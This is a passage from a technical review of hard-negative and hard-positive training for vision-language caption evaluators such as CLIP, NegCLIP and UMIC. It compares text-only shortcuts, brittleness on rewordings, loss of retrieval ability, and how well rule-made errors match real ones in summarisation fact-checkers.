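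Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they balanced only two kinds of clue and that others may remain. Length is an obvious candidate, because a negative with an added detail is nearly always longer than the correct caption and neither text-only model measures length directly.

### What training on such negatives teaches

A test set can be biased without a particular evaluator using the bias. To find out whether CLIP does, Hsieh and colleagues trained it on COCO with negatives made by one rule at a time, as was done for NegCLIP, then tested it on negatives made by the same rule and on SugarCrepe. "Without" means CLIP trained further on COCO captions with no generated negatives.

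| Training negatives | Same rule, without | Same rule, with | SugarCrepe, without | SugarCrepe, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1% | 94.5% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Swapped words | 68.8% | 94.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| Added "no" or "not" | 61.2% | 99.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

For replacements and swaps, about a fifth of the gain carries over to SugarCrepe. For negation, almost none does, but that comparison is less direct because SugarCrepe has no negated captions, so the last row uses its captions with added details instead. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models learned to exploit artefacts. This is probably part of the explanation, but ChatGPT's negatives also differ from the rule-based ones in other ways, so some loss would be likely even without artefacts.

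Another test is to keep the captions and change the picture, as Tan and colleagues did with movements. Any preference that remains must come from the wording. *Flow-CLIP* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to several models, and the table gives the results for NegCLIP.

| Test | Right image | Unrelated image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order, COCO | 87.0% | 20.5% | 20% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 85.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
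| SugarCrepe, swapped | 75.4% | 52.6% | 50% |
| SugarCrepe, added | 85.8% | 76.3% | 50% |

Surprisingly, NegCLIP does no better than guessing on the word-order test when it is given the wrong picture, even though a grammar model can solve the test without any picture. So NegCLIP hasn't learned to prefer well-formed captions in general. It may still prefer them when the picture fits the topic, which would reconcile this result with Hsieh and colleagues' conclusion.

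Only negatives that add details produce a strong preference for the correct caption regardless of the picture, probably because the correct caption is shorter. This preference is weaker in CLIP, which chooses the correct caption 62.3% of the time with unrelated images and 75.1% with the right ones. Tan and colleagues' Δ, which corrects for the preference, is 0.34 for CLIP and 0.40 for NegCLIP, so much of NegCLIP's apparent lead of 10.7 percentage points disappears.

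### CompHall

Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, examines the same question for models that answer questions about pictures. The benchmark, CompHall, has 2,860 questions about position, colour, number, and how a part or piece of clothing relates to its owner (the "part–whole" questions). Each question has one correct answer and two wrong ones, so guessing gives 33% accuracy. The text-only baseline replaces the photograph with a plain grey image.

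One part–whole question asks how the man and the pants are related. The wrong answers are "The pants is wearing the man" and "The man is wearing the wii remote", so the right one is obvious without the picture. On 500 more questions of this type, six models got between 66% and 95% right when a grey image replaced the photograph. With one of the two prompts, every model did better with the grey image than with the photograph. Colour questions did require the photograph, which raised accuracy by 18 to 39 percentage points for the three models that Chodavarapu later trained.

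Chodavarapu fine-tuned these models on CompHall's questions with a loss that combined ordinary training on the correct answer, a margin loss and a softmax ranking loss. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% with the image, which could be chance, and from 39.2% to 44.6% without it. On position questions, the image raised its accuracy by almost 9 points before training but not at all afterwards. The model had apparently become better at guessing answers from the text. But LLaVA-NeXT improved more with the image (from 53.0% to 59.8%) than without it (from 39.0% to 42.6%), and Idefics2 hardly changed.

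To find out what the model had learned from training, Chodavarapu also trained control versions on only some types of question. The test was CV-Bench, whose position questions were written by other people and use different images. The table shows accuracy averaged over both orders of the two answers, so always choosing the first answer would score 50%.

| Model | Before | All types | Position only | Other types only |
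|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2 | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Most of the improvement required training on questions about position, so practice with the question format can't explain it. The improvement also depended on the picture, since accuracy stayed between 49% and 59% without one. Familiarity with the answers doesn't explain all of it either. When LLaVA-NeXT trained only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right", its accuracy on "above" and "below" rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the position questions.

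The training therefore taught LLaVA-NeXT something about position, as well as some clues in the text. But the skill was narrow. On true-or-false statements about position, only LLaVA-NeXT improved, and by at most about 3 points.

The hard negatives may have contributed little. In a test with LLaVA-1.5, training on the correct answers alone gave 51.3% on CompHall, and training with the full loss gave 51.5%. Without the image, both versions scored 45.2%. A model can therefore pick up clues from correct answers too, although this comparison used only one model and one training run per version.

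A bug in the first version of Chodavarapu's loss shows how misleading a biased test can be. The loss averaged over every position in the input, and 97% of these were placeholders for the image, so it contained almost no information about the answers. LLaVA-NeXT trained with this loss got 98.4% on the 500 part–whole questions, and 99.2% with the grey image. But its counting accuracy on CV-Bench fell from 63.1% to 12.6%, well below the 23% expected from guessing.

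### Removing clues from the negatives

The simplest precaution is to run text-only baselines, preferably several. An off-the-shelf plausibility model detects absurd sentences but not overused words, while a model trained on the same negatives can detect both, as in the re-analysis of FOIL. To find out whether a given evaluator uses these wording clues, it is still necessary to test that evaluator with grey or unrelated images.

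A developer can also filter the negatives by likelihood, as Gandhi and colleagues did with their limits of 5 and 8 on the difference in log-probability. This removes the oddest sentences, but the wording still carries a good deal of information about which caption is correct. GPT-2, a language model not used in the filtering, still assigned a higher probability to the correct caption in 56 to 62% of pairs with a replaced object, 65 to 66% with a replaced attribute and 74 to 75% with a replaced relation.

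The filter limits how far apart the log-probabilities of a negative and its original can be, but not which of the two is higher. If every negative has a log-probability 2 lower than its original, all of them pass, and a language model can still pick the correct caption every time by choosing the more probable one.

Gandhi and colleagues therefore also balanced the remaining questions, using three text-only models. Each model then scored the correct caption higher about half the time, but only 27 to 45% of the questions were left, depending on the type of caption. A test set can tolerate such losses, and so can a training set if negatives are easy to generate. However, balancing removes only the clues that the chosen text-only models can detect.

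When a rule replaces one word with another, negatives can easily match correct captions in length. In Gandhi and colleagues' data, the two have similar lengths at every level of complexity. UMIC's rule for repeating and removing words also keeps the average length roughly the same, because it does both equally often. A rule that adds false details makes negatives longer, so the developer would also have to add true details to some of the correct captions to keep length from indicating an error.

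### Comparing the same captions on two images

Wei and colleagues leave the negatives as they are and change the loss. Their method, Flow-CLIP, adds a term that compares the same two captions on the right image *I* and on an unrelated image *J*. If *T*⁺ is the correct caption and *T*⁻ the negative, the correct caption's lead on image *I* is

*m*(*I*) = *s*(*I*, *T*⁺) − *s*(*I*, *T*⁻)

and the additional loss is

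loss = log(1 + e^(−(*m*(*I*) − *m*(*J*))/τ)), with τ = 0.01

The loss is small when the correct caption leads by more on its own image than on the other one. To see what this does to a preference based on wording, suppose that the score is the sum of a part *f* that depends on image and caption together and a part *t* that depends only on the text:

*s*(*I*, *T*) = *f*(*I*, *T*) + *t*(*T*)

The leads on the two images are then

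*m*(*I*) = *f*(*I*, *T*⁺) − *f*(*I*, *T*⁻) + *t*(*T*⁺) − *t*(*T*⁻)

*m*(*J*) = *f*(*J*, *T*⁺) − *f*(*J*, *T*⁻) + *t*(*T*⁺) − *t*(*T*⁻)

Both contain the same term *t*(*T*⁺) − *t*(*T*⁻), so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

*m*(*I*) − *m*(*J*) = [*f*(*I*, *T*⁺) − *f*(*I*, *T*⁻)] − [*f*(*J*, *T*⁺) − *f*(*J*, *T*⁻)]

*t* can't lower this loss, however much higher the evaluator scores plausible sentences. A term that depends only on the image cancels earlier, within each lead.

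The next table uses invented scores for the woman and the fence. The unrelated image is a baseball game.

| Evaluator | Right image: correct, negative | Baseball image: correct, negative | *m*(*I*) − *m*(*J*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.16, 0.10 | 0.24 | almost 0 |

UMIC's margin loss is zero for both evaluators because it uses only the right image. The new loss detects that A ignores the picture.

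But it doesn't guarantee that B checks the details. B's scores could come from multiplying a plausibility score (0.80 or 0.50) by a topic score (1 for the right image, 0.2 for the baseball game), without ever checking who is behind the fence. The cancellation works only if the text preference is added to the rest of the score. Using a similar photograph as *J*, with a woman, a fence and an elephant arranged differently, would reveal this, because the topic score would be about the same for both images. For UMIC, a developer would also have to apply the loss to *z*, the sum before the sigmoid, because the sigmoid prevents exact cancellation.

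Wei and colleagues give the new term a weight of 0.1 and keep the usual contrastive loss with hard negatives, which still rewards text preferences. Even so, adding the term lowered average accuracy with unrelated images from 48.8% to 35.7% on the four tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, where guessing would give 35%. Accuracy with the right images stayed at about 86%.

The effect was much smaller on six other tests, including SugarCrepe. Average accuracy with unrelated images across the six fell only from 51.8% to 50.4%, and on SugarCrepe's added details it was still 59.2%. The model didn't clearly improve at its task either, since with the right images, accuracy rose on some tests of which object has which colour and fell slightly on others. Wei and colleagues didn't test agreement with human ratings.

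The 35.7% average also obscures a side effect. On COCO word order, when the picture was unrelated, the model chose the original caption over its four scrambled copies only 10.8% of the time, about half the 20% expected from guessing. That doesn't matter for matching images to captions, but an evaluator should prefer a well-formed sentence to a scrambled one even when neither matches the picture. In a system like UMIC, the cross-image loss would therefore suit the keyword swaps but not the two grammar rules.

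## Why correct rewordings can lose points

An evaluator that has learned to recognise altered captions may also penalise harmless alterations. A hard positive, which is a small edit that keeps a caption's meaning, tests for this. For example, "two giraffes standing in a field" could become "a pair of giraffes standing in a field".

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues studied the problem in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. In one example, they scored a photograph of brown grass with CLIP and two further-trained versions of it.

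| Caption | True? | CLIP | Trained on hard negatives | Trained on hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown grass (original) | yes | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| blue grass | no | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| chestnut grass | yes | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

CLIP scores the false caption "blue grass" above the true caption "brown grass". Training on hard negatives corrects this, but it also moves "chestnut grass", another true caption, from the highest score to the lowest. Only the third model scores both true captions above the false one.

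### Learning to detect edits

Kamath and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, in which the original caption is always right and the edited copy is always wrong. The model can therefore minimise its loss by checking that a caption roughly fits the picture and then looking for signs of editing, without learning which edits change the meaning.

An evaluator that subtracts 0.3 from any caption that looks edited can reach zero loss with UMIC's margin of 0.2, just like one that only checks plausibility. It subtracts as much from the correct rewording "chestnut grass" as from the error "blue grass", but the rewording never appears in training. If it did, and had to outscore "blue grass" by 0.2, the tie would produce a loss of 0.2, so detecting edits would no longer be enough to reach zero loss.

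A correct rewording can lose points even if the training data contains no false negatives. UMIC may be vulnerable to this because three of its four rules edit the reference caption and always label the result as worse. Lee and colleagues added no hard positives.

However, an evaluator scores each caption without seeing the original beside it. It can detect an edit only if the wording gives it away.

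### The test

Kamath and colleagues took 56,191 captions that already had a hard negative in an earlier test set and added a hard positive to each, for a total of 112,382 edited captions of both kinds. Of the hard positives, 27,443 replace a word or phrase, using a handwritten list of 14 relations and 24 attributes. For example, "near" becomes "next to" and "white" becomes "ivory". The other 28,748 reorder the caption. For example, "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat", while the hard negative is "the open cat and the crouched door".

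Two annotators ranked the captions in 100 examples of each kind. Both gave the right ranking for 97% of the replacements and all of the swaps. But some replacements are clumsy, such as "ingesting woman" for "eating woman". An evaluator that also judges fluency should deduct points for these, but not so many that a false caption scores higher.

If *c* is the original, *n* the hard negative and *p* the hard positive, the three measures are:

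- **Original accuracy:** how often *s*(*c*) > *s*(*n*). Guessing gives 50%.
- **Augmented accuracy:** how often *s*(*c*) and *s*(*p*) are both higher than *s*(*n*). Guessing gives 33.3%.
- **Brittleness:** how often *s*(*n*) lies between *s*(*c*) and *s*(*p*). Lower is better, and guessing again gives 33.3%.

The table compares CLIP with seven versions trained on hard negatives. SVLC is the method of Doveh and colleagues, and SVLC+Pos adds paraphrases as correct captions. The two DAC models combine SVLC's negatives with more detailed captions. All figures are percentages.

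| Model | Replaced: original accuracy | Replaced: augmented accuracy | Replaced: brittleness | Swapped: augmented accuracy | Swapped: brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| CREPE-Swap | 63.5 | 50.4 | 19.8 | 56.7 | 26.0 |
| CREPE-Replace | 73.7 | 53.9 | 23.9 | 57.7 | 25.4 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 | 61.6 | 20.8 |
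| SVLC+Pos | 64.3 | 45.0 | 29.8 | 45.4 | 22.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| DAC-SAM | 86.9 | 55.9 | 32.5 | 56.5 | 25.6 |

On replacements, counting the hard positives lowers DAC-LLM's accuracy from 87.6% to 48.9% and CLIP's from 61.6% to 46.8%, so DAC-LLM's lead shrinks from 26 points to about 2. The fine-tuned models have higher augmented accuracy than CLIP in 11 of the 14 comparisons. Training on hard negatives therefore usually helped, but by much less than it appeared to on the older tests.

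### Does the table support the explanation?

Kamath and colleagues write that brittleness rises after hard-negative training in almost all cases, but in the table it rises in 10 of 14. Part of the rise is also less worrying than it looks, because brittleness doesn't count cases where the model ranks the false caption above both true ones. On replacements, CLIP makes this error 30% of the time and DAC-LLM 11%. Some of DAC-LLM's brittle cases may therefore be ones where CLIP made this error.

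Stronger evidence comes from examples in which only one of the two correct captions beats the false one. On replacements, only the original does so for CLIP in 14.9% of examples (original accuracy minus augmented accuracy), and only the rewording does in 8.3%. For DAC-LLM the shares are 38.7% and 1.4%. Its errors in these examples are almost all on the reworded caption, as they would be if it were detecting edits.

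Swaps show no such pattern. NegCLIP ranks only the reordered caption below the false one in 14.2% of examples, and ranks only the original below it in 12.2%, perhaps because "the open door and the crouched cat" reads as naturally as the original and nothing in it looks edited. The explanation therefore fits replacements much better than swaps.

The paper also argues that oversensitivity carries over from one kind of edit to the other, but the table supports this only from replacements to swaps. The five models trained on replacements average 23.2% brittleness on swaps, slightly above CLIP's 21.7%, and two of the five are below CLIP. The two models trained on swaps average 20.7% on replacements, better than CLIP's 23.2%.

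All these models are versions of CLIP, so the results may not apply to evaluators like UMIC, which process the image and the words together. X-VLM, which also processes them together, had a brittleness of only 16.3% on replacements and 8.1% on swaps. But it had been trained on descriptions from Visual Genome, the source of the test captions, so the comparison isn't fair.

### Lower scores for the original captions

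Hard-negative training also lowered the scores of the unedited captions, by an average of 0.031 across the models. The drop was much larger for DAC-LLM, which averaged 0.160 on the replacement test, compared with CLIP's 0.234. CLIPScore multiplies these scores by 2.5, so correct captions would drop from 0.585 to 0.40.

If every score fell by the same amount, Kendall's tau would not change, but a developer who discards captions below a fixed score would lose many good ones. An uneven drop would also change the ranking of captions across images. DAC-LLM's scores fell unevenly, at least between kinds of caption. Its hard positives averaged 0.131, slightly less than the false captions at 0.134.

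### Training on both kinds of edit

As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues added hard positives to the training data. They had the language model Llama 2 replace a word with a synonym, or reorder a caption containing "and". Each of 591,753 COCO captions got one hard positive and one hard negative, making 1,775,259 captions in total. The loss combines CLIP's usual term with two others, one each for the hard negatives and hard positives.

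They also varied the weight of the hard-negative term while keeping the hard-positive term fixed.

| Training | Replaced: augmented accuracy | Replaced: brittleness | Swapped: augmented accuracy | Swapped: brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 46.8 | 23.2 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| Hard positives only | 49.8 | 15.8 | 51.2 | 25.0 |
| Both, negatives at a quarter of full weight | 55.5 | 16.6 | 59.8 | 22.8 |
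| Both, negatives at full weight | 58.0 | 16.9 | 61.1 | 22.9 |
| Hard negatives only | 55.7 | 21.0 | 60.5 | 25.1 |

Training on both hard negatives and hard positives gives the best augmented accuracy on replacements, 58.0%, with a brittleness of 16.9%. Hard negatives alone reach 55.7%, so the hard positives mainly reduce brittleness. A model trained only on hard positives can learn the opposite shortcut, that edits never matter, and its augmented accuracy is low. Using both kinds matters more than their exact ratio. Raising the weight of the negatives from a quarter to full adds 2.5 points of augmented accuracy on replacements and hardly changes brittleness. On swaps, brittleness stays slightly above CLIP's at every weight.

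The remedy also restored the scores themselves. On the replacement test, original captions averaged 0.232, hard positives 0.231 and hard negatives 0.220.

Adding hard positives mainly helped with attributes, such as colour and size, where augmented accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.7%. For relations, such as "near" and "holding", it fell slightly, from 52.6% to 51.9%. Llama 2 had mostly replaced nouns, but generating more hard positives for relations made no significant difference.

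The improvement didn't carry over between kinds of edit either. A model trained only on replacements, both harmful and harmless, had a brittleness of 26.5% on swaps, worse than CLIP's. A model trained only on swaps reached 51.6% augmented accuracy on replacements, about the same as CREPE-Swap, which was trained without hard positives.

Training an evaluator like UMIC would therefore probably require hard positives to match each rule. Synonyms would balance the keyword swaps, and harmless reorderings the shuffled captions. For the rule that removes words, a program could delete words the sentence doesn't need, leaving a caption such as "a woman hugging a girl holding a suitcase".

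### Freer rewordings

Adding paraphrases as positives didn't help SVLC much, even though they vary more like captions by different people, which usually differ in more than one word. Kamath and colleagues write that the paraphrases made SVLC more oversensitive, but their table shows this only for swaps, where brittleness rose from 20.8% to 22.8%. On replacements, brittleness fell from 39.9% to 29.8%, but original accuracy fell by 12 points, so the paraphrases seem to have weakened what the model learned from its negatives.

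*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and Sastry, 2024) tests freer rewordings. It adds a second correct caption to each SugarCrepe example, with the same meaning but different wording. For "The dog is chasing a cat", the second caption might be "The cat is being chased by a dog". As with augmented accuracy, a model passes only if it scores both correct captions above the false one.

The next table uses results from *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025). CLIC is their own method, trained here on images from the RedCaps collection.

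| Model | Replaced: one correct caption | Replaced: two correct captions | Swapped: one correct caption | Swapped: two correct captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0% | 69.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% |
| NegCLIP | 85.4% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 56.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4% | 53.7% | 74.6% | 32.2% |
| CLIC | 84.8% | 76.0% | 72.6% | 61.5% |

DAC-LLM does best on replacements with one correct caption, but with two it is far below CLIP. On swaps it is no better than guessing. On the one-word replacements it had still been slightly ahead of CLIP, so freer rewordings seem to hurt it more. NegCLIP remains ahead of CLIP, which shows that the damage is not inevitable. (NegCLIP did train on COCO, the source of the test images.)

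CLIC places two random photographs side by side and gives the pair four correct captions and one hard negative. If one photograph shows a horse eating grass and the other a dog chasing a cat, the negative might be "The horse is chasing the cat. The dog is eating the grass". Two of the correct captions contain the same two sentences in opposite orders, and one term in the loss pulls the vectors of these captions together. The other two correct captions describe further details.

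When Peleg and colleagues trained with one correct caption and the hard negative, results improved on SugarCrepe but not consistently on SugarCrepe++. Adding the other correct captions and the extra loss term clearly improved results on SugarCrepe++. *RePair* (2026) also stresses the need to balance hard negatives with hard positives.

In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) use no hard negatives. They train SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to match each image to the noun phrases in its caption, such as "a red couch". Treating the phrase as a bag of words is less useful here, because many pictures contain a couch and something red. On SugarCrepe++, their model's accuracy was 79.7% for replacements and 55.2% for swaps, compared with 73.5% and 49.8% for SigLIP trained on the same captions in the usual way.

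But short phrases may not be enough for every kind of error. Kargi and colleagues also trained on parts of captions, and without the matched foils their model was poor at detecting added false details. Pham and colleagues didn't run that test.

### Damage to general retrieval

Training on hard negatives can also make a model worse at its original task of matching ordinary captions to images. *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2024) measured this on three retrieval test sets. DAC-LLM found a correct caption for an image 36.9% of the time, down from CLIP's 60.0%. But it found the right image for a caption 52.4% of the time, up from CLIP's 45.8%.

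An evaluator compares captions of the same picture, so the first direction is the one that matters. A preference for certain wording could explain the difference between the two directions. Such a preference changes a caption's score by the same amount for every image, so it can affect which caption scores highest for an image but not which image scores highest for a caption.

Oh and colleagues offer another explanation. CLIP gives a caption and its edited copy almost the same vector, so a loss that forces the two apart distorts the vectors of other captions as well. They tried a "local" loss, which compares individual words with parts of the image, and also softened the training in two ways:

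- **Focal loss** gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. If the correct caption has a probability of 0.9, its term is multiplied by (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, the factor is 0.25.
- **Label smoothing** allows for negatives that may be partly correct. With three negatives, the target probabilities become 0.985 for the original and 0.005 for each negative, instead of 1 and 0.

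The table gives the average over 11 tests of detailed understanding, such as SugarCrepe, and the share of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first.

| Hard-negative loss | Detailed understanding | Correct caption found |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 46.1 | 60.0% |
| Whole captions | 54.0 | 47.4% |
| Local | 51.7 | 61.6% |
| Both | 54.4 | 46.9% |
| Both, softened | 53.5 | 58.2% |

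Softening the combined loss recovers most of the lost retrieval ability and lowers detailed understanding by less than one point. Using the local loss alone doesn't reduce retrieval ability, but it improves detailed understanding less.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the hard negatives from that of the rest of the training, but Kamath and colleagues included a control that does. After training on COCO captions alone, CLIP found a correct caption for 66.8% of COCO images. Adding hard negatives lowered this by about 3 points, to 64.0%, and adding hard positives as well brought it to 65.0%. The negatives also accounted for only a small part of the loss in ordinary image classification, where accuracy fell from 63.3% to 53.2% with COCO captions alone and to 50.4% with hard negatives added.

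*A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* reports much greater damage. Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues trained only the text encoder of BLIP. When trained with one correct caption per image and no hard negatives, the model found a correct caption for 52.1% of Flickr30k images. This fell to 25.0% with one hard negative and 19.5% with five. On ShareGPT4V, a set of long descriptions, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 11.9% with one hard negative and 2.3% with five.

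Accuracy fell much less in another of their experiments, where each image had two correct captions. Adding one hard negative lowered accuracy on Flickr30k only from 54.5% to 50.8%, though on ShareGPT4V it still fell from 36.5% to 24.6%. This model also overfitted. Its loss on held-out data rose from 0.86 to 0.95 after the fifth of ten passes, ending far above the training loss of 0.59.

Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest that hard negatives failed because the fixed image encoder couldn't adapt to the finer distinctions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Peleg and colleagues also trained only the text encoder, and their method, CLIC, raised the share of COCO images with a correct caption among the top five results from 74.1% to 76.0%. CLIC had four correct captions for each hard negative, trained for one pass instead of ten, and used ordinary CLIP training in every second step. Any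 of these differences could explain its better result.

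## Rule-made errors and the errors captioning systems make

An evaluator can detect nearly every error that a program inserts and still miss the errors that real systems make. Lee and colleagues didn't check whether UMIC has this problem. The clearest evidence comes from evaluators of text summaries, because people have marked the factual errors in thousands of machine-written summaries.

### FactCC

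Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained an evaluator called FactCC to decide whether a sentence in a summary agrees with the news article. Like Lee and colleagues, they looked at real errors before writing any rules. Wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common. Their program takes a sentence from an article and alters it, as in this invented example:

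| Rule | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | She has moved two giraffes to Leeds Zoo. | correct |
| Translate into another language and back | She has relocated two giraffes to Leeds Zoo. | correct |
| Swap a name | She has moved two giraffes to Bristol Zoo. | wrong |
| Swap a number | She has moved nine giraffes to Leeds Zoo. | wrong |
| Swap a pronoun | He has moved two giraffes to Leeds Zoo. | wrong |
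| Negate the sentence | She hasn't moved two giraffes to Leeds Zoo. | wrong |

The new names and numbers are plausible because they come from the same article. The back-translated sentences are hard positives, which UMIC lacks. The program also repeats or removes random words in both correct and incorrect examples, so that clumsy wording doesn't reveal the label.

This produced about a million training examples. To test FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 sentences from ten summarisation systems. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, which is the average of its accuracy on correct and wrong sentences, so guessing gives 50%. The same network reached only 51.5% after training on a standard collection for logical inference, and 52.1% after training on one for fact checking. Training on rule-made errors therefore helped FactCC detect real ones. Most of its mistakes involved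 common-sense errors in the summaries, which people notice easily but are hard to produce with a rule.

### Planted and real errors compared

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested this kind of training data more thoroughly. They made one synthetic dataset with FactCC's rules. They made another by having a paraphrasing model rewrite each reference summary and keeping the model's tenth-best version, which is more likely to contain a mistake than its best.

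They did this for two collections of news summaries. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries condense a BBC article into one sentence, often in quite different words. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy for three designs of error detector.

| Collection | Synthetic training data | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | FactCC's rules | 94.8–96.4% | 72.3–76.7% |
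| CNN/Daily Mail | Tenth-best paraphrases | 91.2–97.8% | 64.4–72.1% |
| XSum | FactCC's rules | 94.3–96.1% | 50.9–53.6% |
| XSum | Tenth-best paraphrases | 95.9–97.9% | 51.6–54.2% |

On XSum, detectors that had almost solved the synthetic task were barely better than guessing on real errors.

To find out why, Goyal and Durrett sorted the errors by hand. In XSum summaries by BART, a strong model at the time, 60% of the errors added information that wasn't in the article. FactCC's swaps can't add such information because they take their replacements from the article. In CNN/Daily Mail, most errors occurred when a system mixed up the article's facts while shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition in the U.S. Virgin Islands, when they were in hospital after a trip there. The rules produce such mix-ups almost only by swapping pronouns.

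Bad labels may also have contributed to the XSum result. XSum's reference summaries are the opening sentences of the articles, and Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75% of them contain something the rest of the article doesn't support. These references are labeled correct in the synthetic data, so a detector trained on it learns to accept invented details.

Real errors were much better training data. The best detector reached 78.7% when trained on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the wrong words. The other two designs, trained with only one label per summary, reached 65.6% and 70.9%. But the detectors trained on XSum's real errors reached at most 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, so training on real errors doesn't automatically work for another kind of text either.

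The benefits of training on real errors carried over between summarisation systems. For each of four XSum summarisers, Goyal and Durrett compared training with and without that system's own summaries, and accuracy changed by less than three points. If captions behave the same way, an evaluator needs real errors from the kind of caption it will score, such as short COCO captions or long descriptions, but not from every captioner.

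Accuracy on planted errors was also a poor guide to when to stop training, because it rose steadily while accuracy on real errors went up and down. Lee and colleagues probably used a similar measure to decide when to stop training UMIC, so they may have missed a version whose scores agreed better with human judgments.

### Labelling what models really write

*TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) used summaries written by models instead of planting errors. Five summarisation models of different sizes summarised news articles, and a much larger language model then labelled each summary as consistent with its article or not. The researchers compared the resulting dataset with earlier synthetic ones by training the same 11-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from each.

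The next table gives the ROC-AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen consistent summary scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. All the synthetic data came from CNN/Daily Mail articles. ANLI is a collection of human-written logical inference examples. Falsesum replaces phrases using a model trained to do so.

| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 85.0 |
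| FactCC | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Falsesum did slightly better than TrueTeacher on familiar articles, so planted errors can work very well if a developer makes them carefully. On XSum, both kinds of planted error did far worse than ANLI, which contains no summaries with planted errors. TrueTeacher's XSum score is slightly inflated, because Gekhman and colleagues had trained their five summarisation models on XSum, so the training summaries probably resembled the test summaries in style.

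### More realistic edits

A developer can also try to make planted errors more like real ones. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Xu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) introduces SEScore, a metric developed mainly for translation that compares a candidate with a reference and doesn't use an image. A program creates its training data by making up to five edits to different parts of a sentence. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces words, or swaps two nearby ones. Language models supply the new words so that they fit the context.

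Each edit also gets a penalty. An entailment model estimates the probability that the sentence before the edit implies the sentence after it, and the probability of the reverse. If both are at least 90%, the penalty is 1. Otherwise it is 5. SEScore learns to predict a sentence's total penalty, so unlike UMIC, it is trained on labels for how bad a sentence is.

The penalties still depend on text alone. Changing "two giraffes standing in a field" to "three giraffes standing in a field" should get a penalty of 5. Changing "field" to "grassy field" would probably get the same penalty, because the original doesn't imply grass. But the new caption may well be true of the picture, so a false negative can get the larger penalty.

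Xu and colleagues trained SEScore on 40,000 sentences made by editing COCO captions, then tested it on the 2015 COCO captioning competition. Its system-level Pearson correlation with people's ratings of correctness was 0.781, compared with 0.763 for CIDEr and 0.720 for Cui and colleagues' classifier. With only about a dozen systems, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Across four translation test sets, training on the planted errors with equal penalties raised Kendall's tau by 0.05 to 0.12 over an untrained language model. Using two levels of penalty added another 0.01 to 0.04. The most useful kind of edit depended on the language pair. Swapped words alone worked almost as well as all four edits together for Chinese-to-English translation, but much less well for English-to-German. Xu and colleagues conclude that the value of an edit depends on which errors the systems make.

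*SESCORE2* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) takes its edits from other human sentences. It finds a similar sentence in a large collection, lists the changes that would turn the original into that sentence, and applies only some of them. For example, if the original is "two giraffes standing in a field" and the similar sentence is "three giraffes standing under a tree", applying only the first change gives "three giraffes standing in a field", a realistic error.

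Using retrieved insertions and replacements instead of random ones more than doubled the correlation with human ratings of translations. Over four text-generation tasks, none of which was captioning, SEScore2's average tau was 0.279, compared with SEScore's 0.246.

When the developers trained SEScore2 further on human ratings of news translations, its tau rose from 0.287 to 0.312 on news but fell from 0.265 to 0.229 on talks. As with Goyal and Durrett's detectors, human labels from one kind of text didn't help with another.

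### A linear head trained on edited captions

The most detailed experiments on images are by Li and colleagues, whose proof about the ideal score appeared in the section on losses. Their linear head uses a frozen multimodal language model, Qwen3-VL. It scores a caption from the outputs of one of the model's intermediate layers, averaged over the caption's tokens. For the smallest Qwen3-VL, which has two billion parameters, the head has only 2,048 weights.

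The correct examples are human-written captions of web images, about 150 words long on average. A program edits them to make the negatives, for example by changing "a red fence" to "a blue fence". In about two-thirds of the negatives, it replaces words for colour, number, size or position. For the rest, it joins the start of one caption to the end of another, reorders and drops sentences, or uses another image's caption.

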